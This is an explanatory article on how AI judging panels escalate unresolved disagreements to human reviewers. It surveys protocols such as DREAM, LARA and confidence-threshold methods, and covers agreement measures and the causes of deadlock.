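# Human Tie-Breaking When AI Judges Disagree

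## AI judging panels and the cases they leave unresolved

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade, label or compare pieces of work, most often the output of other language models. A panel is two or more AI judges that judge the same case. Developers use panels to score new models, label data and check documents. In some panels, the judges (then usually called agents) also debate, reading each other's arguments and sometimes revising their verdicts over several rounds. If the agents still disagree after the last round, the case needs another decision-maker, and many designs give it to a person.

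### What an AI judge does

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic operation of judging as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is whatever else the judge receives (instructions, a scoring guide, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. A judge of this kind has only x, C and its training to use. The survey distinguishes it from more active systems that run code or search for documents before deciding. It reports no uniform advantage for the active systems on three standard tests of judging, though those tests use fixed pairs of answers and give little scope for gathering evidence.

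Yu's survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes three common modes of AI judging. A pointwise judge scores one output at a time, such as four out of five for coherence. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A checklist judge works through specific criteria, such as by extracting every factual claim from an answer and comparing each with a source. The mode affects what a disagreement looks like. Scores of three and four can sensibly be averaged, but there is no midpoint between "correct" and "incorrect".

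### From two annotators to hybrid panels

Since before language models, people who build reference data for language software have had two annotators label each text separately and a third resolve the differences. *Assessing the Performance of Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems* describes a hospital version in which two outside medical experts label the same documents without communicating, and another clinical expert from the same institution makes the final decision wherever they disagree.

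Projects have differed in how much freedom they give the third person. In *Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature* (2011), the third annotator could ask the first two to explain their reasoning. In *SemClinBr*, a collection of Portuguese clinical texts, the adjudicator could delete annotations, including ones that both annotators had made, but could not add any. This rule was meant to keep the reference labels from resting on one person's opinion.

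Human labelling is slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures mostly count words shared with a reference text. By 2023 researchers were using a single strong model, usually GPT-4, as the judge instead. This was fast and took meaning into account, but it introduced biases. Yu's survey lists biases toward long answers and toward phrasing like the judge's own, and describes an attack in which GPT-4 gave high rankings to a meaningless reply presented in the right way.

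*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to fix this by copying how human annotation teams work. It gave copies of one model different personas and had them discuss which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents did not have to agree; comparisons were decided by majority vote and scores were averaged. On 80 open-ended questions, a single GPT-4 judge matched the human majority 61.3% of the time and the GPT-4 group 63.8%, a difference of two questions. With the weaker ChatGPT, the gain was five questions. When every agent had the same persona, the group largely lost its advantage over a single judge. Yu credits ChatEval with correlations 10–16% better than single-agent prompting, but the original paper reports that margin over an earlier method, G-Eval, and an improvement of 3–4% over a single GPT-4 agent.

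Other panels judge without discussion. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) pooled separate verdicts from three smaller models built by different companies, partly to reduce self-preference. On one question set, each model's score was most inflated when it judged itself. The pooled verdicts agreed with human graders better than GPT-4's did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Adding more judges has limited benefit, however, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026) estimated in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that, by one measure, a 32-judge panel is worth only about two independent votes.

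Human experts disagree a good deal too. For Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, three experts checked whether AI coding systems had met 365 requirements, and pairs of them differed on roughly 10–30% of the verdicts. The experts then argued until they reached consensus, which took 28.5 hours on top of the 58 they had already spent. A plain majority vote on their first verdicts would have matched that consensus about 94% of the time. (Yu reports that the AI judge in this study departed from the human majority in only 0.3% of cases. That figure is a gap between overall pass rates; requirement by requirement, the judge differed from the human consensus about a tenth of the time.)

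Debate research rarely gave a person the final decision. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) classified 151 debate designs from 141 studies collected up to July 2025. The debating agents decided as a group in 52.3% of the designs, and a designated judge agent decided in 39.1%. Another 4.0% called in a judge only when the group tied or failed to agree. The remaining 4.6% used other arrangements, including leaving the decision to the user. Of the 97 designs with a stated rule for reaching the answer, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required consensus.

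Hybrid systems that send disputes to people have since become easier to find. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), Ban, Choi and colleagues pass persistent disagreements to human annotators along with the agents' arguments. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, proposes automating unanimous cases and sending split ones to human experts. *TRAE* (2026), a system for labelling text about companies' environmental and social conduct, can send uncertain cases either to an expert or to a debate that another AI judge concludes.

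The most detailed recent example is an accounting study, *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Three models from different companies each labelled 20,000 pairings of a reporting rule with a passage from a financial statement, working in parallel without debating. They were unanimous on 55.8% of the pairs, split 2–1 on 44.0% and split three ways on 0.2%. Junior analysts then labelled the disputed pairs without seeing the models' labels, usually with only one analyst per pair. Several analysts labelled a small set, and two senior specialists reviewed their disagreements and the pairs flagged as difficult. Two pairs remained unresolved, and the researchers left them out of the published data.

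### One case from start to finish

Suppose a museum is testing a chatbot that answers visitors' questions, and three agents grade 1,000 of its replies as correct or incorrect. One visitor asked whether the ticket price went up this year, and the chatbot said no. Each agent receives the question, the reply and the museum's price lists. Agents A and B grade the reply correct because the adult ticket price hasn't changed. Agent C grades it incorrect and cites a line showing that group tickets went up.

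The museum's protocol, the set of rules the panel follows, requires consensus, which is the level of agreement needed for a panel's verdict to be accepted. Here, as in most designs that use the term, consensus means unanimity. The protocol allows three rounds. In round two, the agents read each other's arguments and B switches to C's side, but A maintains that someone asking about "the ticket price" means the ordinary adult ticket. Round three changes nothing, so the panel finishes 2–1 for "incorrect". That verdict began as the minority view but is now the majority view, the one most of the agents support. A panel of four could have split evenly, leaving no majority view.

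A museum that relied on majority voting would record "incorrect" without further review. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), taking a majority vote among either models or people raised agreement between the two groups. But according to the same study, a vote can also override a defensible minority reading. A's reading of the question may be one of these.

Under the unanimity rule this case is unresolved, meaning that the panel has not reached consensus when its rounds run out. The museum's software therefore escalates it, which means sending it to another decision-maker. The adjudicator is whoever gives the final verdict, which can be another model. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) describes a debate system for checking summaries in which several AI adjudicators read the agents' arguments in different random orders and then vote. In *Who judges the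 judges?* (2026), a cheap judge hands a case to a stronger one when its own confidence is low.

A member of the museum's ticket staff serves as the reviewer, or human adjudicator. She might receive the debate record, which contains the agents' arguments, the evidence they cited and their verdicts. Or she might work under blind review, judging the case before she sees anyone else's verdict. She reads the price lists, decides that a visitor could well have been asking about a group, and rules the reply incorrect.

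The museum also wants to know how far its graders agree in general, and for this the usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Say two agents grade the same 100 replies and each passes 80 of them. Both pass 72 and both fail 12, so they agree on 84%. Two graders who handed out passes at random at that rate would already agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was available:

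κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Verga and colleagues note that opinions vary on how to read the values in between, but they treat anything above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong. By that standard, 84% agreement is less than moderate, because its kappa is below 0.6. ChatEval's GPT-4 group reached a kappa of 0.40 against the human majority, and a single GPT-4 judge reached 0.36.

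Kappa can be high between two graders who make the same mistakes, so measuring correctness requires a trusted set of answers. It also requires a score that isn't inflated when one class is much more common than the other. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 replies are correct and 100 are not. A judge that passes every reply is 90% accurate but useless. A better judge that recognises 855 of the correct replies (95%) and catches 60 of the incorrect ones (60%) is still only 91.5% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of correct verdicts in each class, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The first judge scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, and the second scores (95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5%. Gaps between classes can be just as wide in practice. One single-model judge that Ban and colleagues tested was right on 97.5% of one class and 50.2% of the other, for a balanced accuracy of 73.9%.

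### Three jobs for people

The ticket clerk was breaking a tie, a term used loosely here to include 2–1 splits as well as even ones. A tie-breaker sees only the cases the panel fails to settle, so the workload depends on how often the agents disagree. At the museum, they might disagree on 50 replies in 1,000. In the study by Akasukpe and colleagues, they disagreed on 44% of the data. In the accounting study, unanimous labels stood without human review.

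Agents can all settle on a wrong verdict, which researchers call false consensus, and then there is no disagreement to alert anyone. People can estimate how often consensus is wrong by checking a random selection of agreed cases, called an audit sample. If the clerk's colleagues recheck 100 agreed replies and overturn four, the museum can put the error rate at about 4%, give or take a few points, but it still won't know which of the unchecked verdicts are wrong.

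Researchers already run similar checks on single judges. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) tested an AI judge against an expert's labels for 320 responses, 100 of which a second expert labelled blind. On one of the main coding categories, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts, so the judge agreed with the first expert almost as well as the second expert did.

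A person can also approve every verdict, unanimous or not, before it takes effect. Yu recommends keeping people for "edge cases or final confirmation". Final confirmation requires the museum's staff to review all 1,000 replies, nearly all of which already have a verdict, and not just the edge cases. The two tasks can overlap in practice. *SemClinBr*'s adjudicator settled disputes and could also remove annotations on which both annotators agreed.

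The roles can also be reversed. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), two people labelled job advertisements and an AI judge cast the third vote, which settled any yes-or-no label the people disagreed on.

In the museum case, it is unclear whether the ticket clerk was the right adjudicator, or whether a stronger model or an outside specialist should have decided it. It is also unclear how much her work improves the full set of 1,000 verdicts when she handles perhaps 50 of them. Her ruling matched the agents' majority, but if she had access to the debate record, the match alone is not enough to tell whether she based her ruling on the price lists or on the agents' 2–1 vote.

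## How a protocol decides that agreement has failed

A panel that can escalate needs a trigger, a rule for deciding when the agents should stop and someone else should take the case. The simplest trigger is disagreement. If the verdicts still differ after the last round, the case goes to a person. Other triggers use a single judge's confidence and don't need a panel. The choice of trigger determines which cases people see and how many.

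### The DREAM protocol

DREAM is the debate system that Ban and colleagues built to fill gaps in the data used for testing search engines. Each case has a search question, a list of accepted answers and a passage of text. The agents label the passage "relevant" if it supports at least one of the answers and "irrelevant" if it doesn't. Suppose the question asks when a bridge opened, and the accepted answer is 1932. A passage saying the bridge opened to traffic that year is relevant, and a passage about its paint is irrelevant. A passage saying builders finished the bridge in 1932 is harder to label, because the bridge may have opened later.

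The protocol uses two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as agents. One starts from the position that the passage is relevant and the other from the position that it isn't, so that both positions are considered. Both agents run at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output. Without opposed starting positions, they would tend to give the same answer to the same prompt, and their agreement would mean little.

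In round one, each agent reads the case, criticises the other's position, quotes the sentences it relies on and gives its own label, which can differ from its starting position. The software then compares the two labels. If they match, the debate ends and that label becomes final. If they differ, each agent reads both sets of arguments and tries again. After a second mismatch, the case goes to human reviewers along with the agents' final arguments. In a separate test, these arguments made reviewers more accurate.

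Ban and colleagues write this as a labelling function with two branches:

DREAM(q, c) = y, if both agents give the label y in the same round j, for some j ≤ R

DREAM(q, c) = Human(q, c, h), otherwise

Here q is the question with its accepted answers, c is the passage, R is the maximum number of rounds and h is the debate record from the last round. The function contains no confidence score, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Ban and colleagues set R to two after trying one, two and three rounds, with another model settling the leftover disputes. Balanced accuracy was 90.0% with one round, 93.3% with two and 93.2% with three. When they swapped which agent started on which side, 654 of the 676 cases that the agents settled kept the same label.

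In the full run, the agents debated 116,622 cases and still disagreed on 12,182 of them (10.4%) after round one. The agents start on opposite sides, so when their labels match, exactly one of them has changed position. Round two settled two-thirds of the remaining disputes and left 4,056 cases, or 3.5% of the total, for people. That share ranged from 1.3% on a set of Google queries paired with Wikipedia pages to 4.4% on science questions. Three crowd workers voted on each escalated case, so people made at least 12,168 judgments, at a cost of about $506.

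The 3.5% counts only cases that remained after an earlier filter. The researchers had three different models read each of 296,053 cases and discarded the 179,431 that all three called irrelevant before any debate. People therefore saw 1.4% of the original pool, and a team that skipped the filter could report a much lower escalation rate for roughly the same human work.

### Escalating on one judge's confidence

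An older way to divide work between a model and people is to give people the cases on which the model is least confident. Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2024) developed a version called LARA in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*. LARA calculates the margin between the model's two highest label probabilities. If the model gives "relevant" a probability of 0.55 and "irrelevant" 0.45, the margin is only 0.10, so the case is a good candidate for human judgment.

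Raw probabilities can be misleading, however. Suppose a model calls passages relevant too readily, and only half of the passages it rates 0.8 relevant really are. Their raw margin of 0.6 suggests that the model's label is reliable, but it is right only half the time. Takehi and colleagues prove that a human label can remove the most error where the true margin is smallest, so LARA tries to estimate the true margins as it goes. It sends a person the case with the smallest estimated margin, uses the answer to correct the model's probabilities, and recalculates the margins to choose the next case. When the budget for human labels runs out, LARA uses the corrected probabilities to label the remaining cases.

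LARA's workload is therefore known in advance, while DREAM's depends on how the debates go. But each human answer in LARA affects which case comes next, so several reviewers can't simply divide the cases among themselves. Takehi and colleagues propose grouping the search topics by reviewer and using up one group's budget before starting on the next.

Ban and colleagues compared the two methods on 700 cases with expert labels, using Llama 3.3 for both. The accuracy figures below cover only the cases that each method decided without a person.

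| Method | Sent to people | Correct on irrelevant passages | Correct on relevant passages | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% |
| LARA | 3.5% | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% |
| LARA | 12.5% | 76.1% | 91.6% | 83.9% |
| LARA | 25.0% | 80.2% | 95.3% | 87.8% |
| LARA | 50.0% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| DREAM | 3.5% | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% |

At the same 3.5% escalation rate, DREAM is 13 points ahead of LARA, which catches up only when it escalates somewhere between 25% and 50% of cases. Most of DREAM's lead must come from debate producing better labels. At 3.5%, only about 25 of the 700 cases go to people. LARA got roughly 140 of its remaining cases wrong and DREAM about 40, a difference far larger than any choice of 25 cases could produce. Ban and colleagues conclude that disagreement identifies hard cases better than one model's confidence does,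 which may be true but can't explain most of the gap.

The small test set also put LARA at a disadvantage, because it provided only 25 human answers to learn from. The smallest collection in Takehi and colleagues' own experiments has 60,075 cases, which would provide about 2,100 human answers at the same rate. DREAM's extra computing cost hardly matters, because a debate costs about seven times as much as a single judge's verdict but only $0.0005 per case, compared with about $0.10 for a human label.

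### Thresholds with a guarantee

DREAM and LARA make no promise about how accurate the accepted labels will be. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, begin with such a promise and work back to the threshold. Their judge compares two answers and says which is better. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the method looks for a confidence threshold λ that satisfies

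P(the judge agrees with people | its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

The judge decides the cases that reach the threshold and declines the others. When several people have labelled a case, the judge counts as agreeing with them if it agrees with the majority.

To find λ, the method needs a calibration set of cases that people have already labelled, usually about 500. Jung and colleagues calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with the judge's mistakes on this set, and they require that rate to be within the limit. They don't simply lower the threshold until the observed error rate reaches the limit, because the true rate could be higher. If 200 calibration cases clear a threshold and the judge gets 20 of them wrong, for example, the true error rate could easily be 12% and not 10%. The user also chooses δ, the acceptable risk that the calibration set makes the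 judge look accurate enough when it isn't. With α and δ both at 10%, the judge can get at most 14 of the 200 cases wrong.

The method tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting with a very strict one such as 0.999 and working down until one fails. Trying many thresholds in any order and keeping the most convenient would make it more likely that the chosen one had passed by chance. With a fixed order, the method can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold whose true error rate is too high, which happens with probability at most δ.

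Jung and colleagues tested this method on summaries of online posts, with a 10% error limit and 1,000 random splits of the data. It stayed within the limit in 90.8% of the splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the cases. The obvious approach, using GPT-4, stayed within the limit in only 47.5%.

When a judge declines a case, the method escalates it to a stronger model. Mistral-7B, a small, cheap model, goes first, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Each has its own threshold, calibrated on the cases that the earlier models declined, and each gets a third of the overall risk δ. If GPT-4 also declines, the case gets no verdict. The procedure doesn't include a human reviewer, who would have to judge the remaining 44.3% of the summaries.

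Jung and colleagues calculate the method's confidence score by prompting the same judge five times, each time with examples of a different human annotator's past choices, and averaging the probabilities. If these simulated annotators disagree, confidence falls. For GPT-4 on the summaries, this approach reduced the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from about 20 percentage points to 4.

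Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, change both the confidence score and the guarantee. Judges that compare two answers often favour one position, such as whichever answer comes first. SCOPE asks the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averages the two probabilities for the same answer. If a judge gives an answer 0.95 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, the average is 0.55. SCOPE then turns the average, p̄, into an uncertainty score:

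s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The score is highest when p̄ is 0.5, so the judge in this example counts as almost completely unsure, even though it sounded certain both times.

SCOPE's guarantee limits the error rate on average over all the calibration sets a user might draw. Jung and colleagues' guarantee is stricter because it covers the particular set the user drew, with a small risk of failure. With a 10% limit, a threshold passes SCOPE's calibration if the number of wrong verdicts among those accepted from the calibration set is at least 1 below 10% of the accepted total. This margin allows for the possibility that the judge is wrong on a new case. Out of 200 accepted verdicts, 19 can be wrong, compared with 14 under the stricter rule.

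The looser rule lets the judge decide more cases, but an unlucky calibration set can leave the real error rate above the limit. SCOPE's error rate averaged 9.7–9.9% over 1,000 random splits, against a limit of 10%, so many splits probably exceeded the limit. SCOPE also needs the model's internal probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, and it works only for choices between two answers.

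Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues calibrated their method on one group of chatbots and tested it on another, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs. A bigger change, such as a new subject or language, could be harder to handle.

### What a doubtful verdict means

A judge's stated confidence is simpler to obtain but nearly useless. Badshah and colleagues tested it with four 2024 models on three benchmarks, and it was never meaningfully better than chance at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, when asking it to predict the results of rolling weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 90.9 out of 100 when the description gave no information about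 the weighting, but 14.8 when the description was detailed and the predictions were almost exactly right.

Lail also argues that a verdict can be doubtful either because people disagree about the case or because the judge doesn't know what people would say. More expert labels help only with the second cause, but the usual uncertainty scores add the two together. If 50 people have already labelled a case and split evenly, its uncertainty score is at the maximum, yet a 51st label would add almost nothing.

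Lail's method estimates how much one more label would reveal, based on the labels already collected and how much the judge's predictions can be trusted. In a test on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, the method chose a tenth of the pairs for extra labels. Labelling these pairs removed 83% more error than labelling pairs chosen by overall uncertainty. However, picking the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so it isn't clear that the more elaborate method is worth using.

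Disagreement between agents can have the same two causes. DREAM's agents might stay split over the passage about finishing the bridge because reasonable people would also disagree about it. In another case, one agent may have misread a date. DREAM sends both cases to a person. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, uses the pattern of disagreement among agents, not just its presence, to predict when review by people with different views might be useful.

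Protocols can also combine triggers. *TRAE* accepts a label only if the agents are unanimous and their confidence is high enough. When a debate with an AI judge settled the remaining cases, the results matched expert labels more often than a majority vote did, at every confidence threshold tested.

### When the verdicts stop changing

DREAM ends the debate after two rounds even if the agents are still changing their answers. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) look for the point at which more rounds stop making a difference. Their panels of seven agents debate for up to ten rounds, stopping early if all seven agree. Otherwise a majority vote decides at the end, so no case goes to a person.

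After each round of debate, Hu and colleagues count how many of the seven agents are right on each case in a test set. They fit a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to these counts, which allows for one cluster of cases where most agents are right and another where most are wrong. They then compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions fitted for this round and the previous one. When this gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, they stop the debate for the whole set.

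Debates stopped after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and the task, and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all ten. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the stopping rule took four to eight rounds and was at most 0.6 points more accurate than a fixed three-round debate. It therefore used more rounds than the fixed debate, although Hu and colleagues describe it as using fewer.

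A panel can be stable without agreeing, as when four agents hold one verdict and three hold the other, round after round. Stability can also hide changes in individual cases, because one panel's change from right to wrong can cancel out another's change from wrong to right. A panel can also agree on the wrong verdict. On one benchmark, most panels ended up with either seven correct agents or none.

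Because the method counts correct verdicts, it works only where the right answers are known. A developer could use it to decide how many rounds to allow for a type of task, but not to tell when to stop the debate on a new case. For a new case, a protocol could escalate once no agent has changed its verdict for two rounds.

### How the rule sets the workload

The number of agents and the level of agreement required can change the human workload enormously. Suppose several agents answer a yes-or-no question without debating, and each has a 10% chance of departing from the usual verdict, independently of the others. The share of cases that goes to people would be:

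| Agents | If all must agree | If a majority is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 34% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 0% |

If all agents must agree, each extra agent is another possible dissenter. If a majority is enough, an odd panel always reaches a verdict on a yes-or-no question, and an even panel escalates only ties. With two agents the two rules are identical, because any disagreement is a tie. In practice models tend to make the same mistakes, so the unanimity figures would rise more slowly than in the table, and debate would reduce them further.

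In the accounting study by Akasukpe and colleagues, the unanimity rule left about 8,800 of the 20,000 pairs for people to label. If two matching labels had been enough to settle a pair, people would have seen only about 40 of these, and the others would have taken the majority's label even when it was wrong.

When Ban and colleagues enlarged the panel to four Llama agents and required all four to agree, the share of escalated cases rose from 3.5% to 11.2%. At that rate, people would have to review about 13,000 cases from the full run instead of 4,056. Balanced accuracy on the labels the panel agreed on fell from 95.2% to 94.3%. The four agents caught more of the irrelevant passages but agreed less often that a passage was relevant. A panel of two Llama agents and two agents using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B escalated 13.0% of cases and had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%.

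A low escalation rate can mean that the agents are agreeing on wrong answers. Two Qwen agents escalated only 2.6% of cases to people, fewer than the Llama pair, but they were wrong more often on the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 89.0%. Pairing one Llama agent with one Qwen agent raised the escalation rate to about 6.5%, with an accuracy of 92.3% or 93.7% depending on which model started on which side.

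With a confidence threshold, the human workload depends mainly on how much error the user will accept. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, SCOPE using Llama 3.1 70B decided only 7.2% of comparisons at a 5% error limit, which would leave nearly all of them to people. It decided 54.3% at a 10% limit and all of them at 25%. The workload also depends on how difficult the material is. With the same model and a 10% limit, SCOPE decided 93.5% of comparisons on RewardBench, another dataset.

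DREAM's headline figures, including the 3.5% escalation rate, the 95.2% accuracy and the comparison with LARA, all depend on Llama 3.3. The Qwen tests are the main evidence of how the protocol behaves with other models, and both Llama 3.3 and the Qwen model are about two years old. A pair of 2026 models might disagree less because both are usually right, or because they are similar enough to make the same mistakes, and the escalation rate would look the same in either case. A team adopting DREAM now would need to test its chosen models on a few hundred cases with known answers before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

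## What the unresolved cases contain

A panel can fail to agree because one agent made a mistake, evidence is missing, the grading rule is ambiguous, or the answer depends on values or tastes that differ between people. A protocol that escalates every disagreement treats these cases alike, but only some of them have a right answer for the reviewer to find, and her verdict means something different in each.

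### Four causes of deadlock

Suppose the museum's chatbot tells a visitor that the museum closes at five on Sundays. Two agents grade the reply correct, and a third grades it incorrect because it read the Saturday line of the timetable by accident. The reviewer can correct this mistake by checking the timetable, and any careful colleague would reach the same verdict.

In another case, the chatbot says that the café serves gluten-free cake, but the agents have no menu to check. One agent fails the reply because nothing supports it, and another passes it because nothing contradicts it. A reviewer with the same documents has to guess too, unless she can find the menu or record no verdict.

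The grading rule may be unclear. For example, a rule that replies must be "complete" may not specify whether a reply with the right opening hours but no last-entry time qualifies. The reviewer has to decide what "complete" means, and the museum should then apply her interpretation to every similar reply. Another reviewer could interpret the word differently without making a mistake.

Finally, the agents may be comparing two accurate answers to a child's question about mummies, one short and friendly and the other detailed. The reviewer's verdict is then a preference, which can be the museum's if the museum has chosen one but is otherwise her own.

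Some of these cases never reach a reviewer, because agents don't always disagree when they lack evidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges whether 200 chatbot answers contained made-up claims, without giving them any source to check. The judges matched the human labels 53.5–56.0% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%, but their average confidence was 91–96%. AI judges may do better when they can answer "unknown", an option DREAM's agents don't have. In 64 simple tests with that option, 14 of 15 AI judges made no mistakes, and the other failed only by returning three invalid outputs.

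### When one judge is wrong

Li and colleagues also looked at why two judges disagreed. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and writes no reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that can reason before answering, costs about 277 times as much per verdict. The two judged the same cases independently.

A member of the research team then reviewed 183 cases. These were every case in a 990-case subset on which at least one judge had disagreed with the official label, plus 20 cases on which both had matched it. The reviewer saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts. When comparing two responses, the reviewer could choose either one, call both acceptable, call neither acceptable, or answer "cannot determine". Li and colleagues count the last three options as indecisive. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, reviewed the same cases separately, and one of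 the paper's authors made the final decision on the 39 where the model and the reviewer disagreed.

| Dataset | Material | Disagreements | Human sided with GPT-6 | Human sided with JEV | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding problems | 69 of 350 | 57 | 1 | 11 |
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 29 of 400 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| HaluEval | Whether evidence supports an answer | 10 of 240 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

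JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so a disagreement usually means that one judge has made a mistake. Here the mistake was nearly always JEV's. On reasoning, coding and maths, the human sided with GPT-6 43 times and never with JEV. JEV does about as well as GPT-6 when the verdict is clear from the text, but it falls behind when a judge has to work something out. On logic puzzles, JEV was right 68.4% of the time, while GPT-6 was right 95.9% of the time.

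The disagreements on RewardBench were less one-sided than those on JudgeBench. Nearly a quarter were indecisive, compared with 16% on JudgeBench, although with only 29 RewardBench cases that gap could easily be chance. The difference is clearer among the decided cases, where JEV won 5 of 22 on RewardBench and 1 of 58 on JudgeBench. The human reviewer and Claude also agreed less on RewardBench (kappa 0.29, against 0.74 on JudgeBench), which suggests that its cases leave more room for opinion.

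An official answer key can make an open case look settled. JudgeBench's labels favoured JEV in nine of the 69 disagreements, but the human agreed with the label on only one, sided with GPT-6 on another and was indecisive on seven. On 15 other JudgeBench cases, the two judges agreed with each other but not with the label. Ten of these were indecisive, six because both responses were acceptable. A protocol that escalates only disagreements between the judges would not have sent any of the 15 to a person.

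The 57–1 result depends heavily on the choice of judges. JEV and GPT-6 are very unequal on this material, and they had no chance to correct each other. Debate between well-matched agents would probably remove many simple mistakes before the last round, so a larger share of the cases left for the reviewer would be open questions. Members of the research team made the human decisions, and the author who settled the 39 cases already knew the overall results.

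### When people read a rule differently

Experts who have the same facts can disagree when a rule is ambiguous. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 AI judges grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Each grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay, and graded without seeing the others' scores.

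Under the regulation, an essay's score depends on whether its final answer is correct and how good its reasoning is. An essay with a correct final answer earns 0–1 points out of 10 if its reasoning is "unusable", 5–6 if it is "acceptable" and 7–8 if it is "good". Three of the essays reached the right conclusion on a company law question but didn't cite the section that the model answer treats as decisive, which makes an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. The regulation doesn't cover this omission.

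One of these essays received 1 point from examiner A, 7 from B and 8 from C. A considered the reasoning unusable without the citation. B and C gave credit for a good-faith argument that the essay made without naming the section. The same split appeared on all three essays, where A averaged 1.3 points, B 6.7 and C 7.2. A was only slightly stricter on the other 12 essays, averaging 5.5 points to B's 6.3 and C's 6.1.

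Most of the AI judges scored much closer to B and C than to A. On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 averaged at least 5 points, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came near A, but it gave scores of 1, 5.5 and 0.5, so it didn't apply the strict reading consistently. Some of the 22 took a middle position, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the group as converging on the majority's reading. On the essay that the examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which meant "acceptable" reasoning. All three noticed the missing citation, so they differed from the examiners only about how much it mattered.

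These three AI judges agreed with one another far more than the examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that handles several raters and numerical scores, was 0.77 for the AI judges and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so one unclear rule caused almost all of the gap.

High agreement among AI judges can therefore mean that they have all interpreted an unclear rule similarly. Such a panel might never escalate the essays. If it did, the candidate's score would depend on whether A or B reviewed the essay. Either reviewer would be interpreting the regulation, and it would be fair to apply that interpretation to every essay with the same omission. The exam board could also rewrite the regulation to prevent the dispute from recurring.

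This is a close look at one ambiguity, involving three examiners and three essays that all lack the same citation. The examiners didn't compare their interpretations before grading, though doing so might have exposed the gap in the regulation.

### When people want different things

Judges can agree on what two responses are like and still disagree on which is better. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. Part of the analysis excludes two judges whose answers depended too much on the order of the responses.

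In one comparison of home-workout advice, the other 19 judges split 8–11 on which response was better. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found response A more insightful. They appear to have disagreed about which quality mattered more. This pattern was common. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, not far below the 91.9% for judges that preferred the same response.

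But the disputes are less a matter of taste than they appear from these averages. Judges that preferred different responses agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer only 66.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In many of these disputes, at least one judge had probably made a mistake.

Cao and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using only cases in which two judges had both assessed at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one. The judges still preferred different responses in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 26% in the full collection. The two sets of cases differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that different priorities explain a good part of the disagreement, though not all of it.

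Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 comparisons that had divided the AI judges. On average, two of them agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time and on its attributes 92.8% of the time. In a 5–2 vote, 52% of pairs agree, and in a 6–1 vote, 71% do. The researchers selected these cases by hand, so the results show that people can divide this way but not how often they do.

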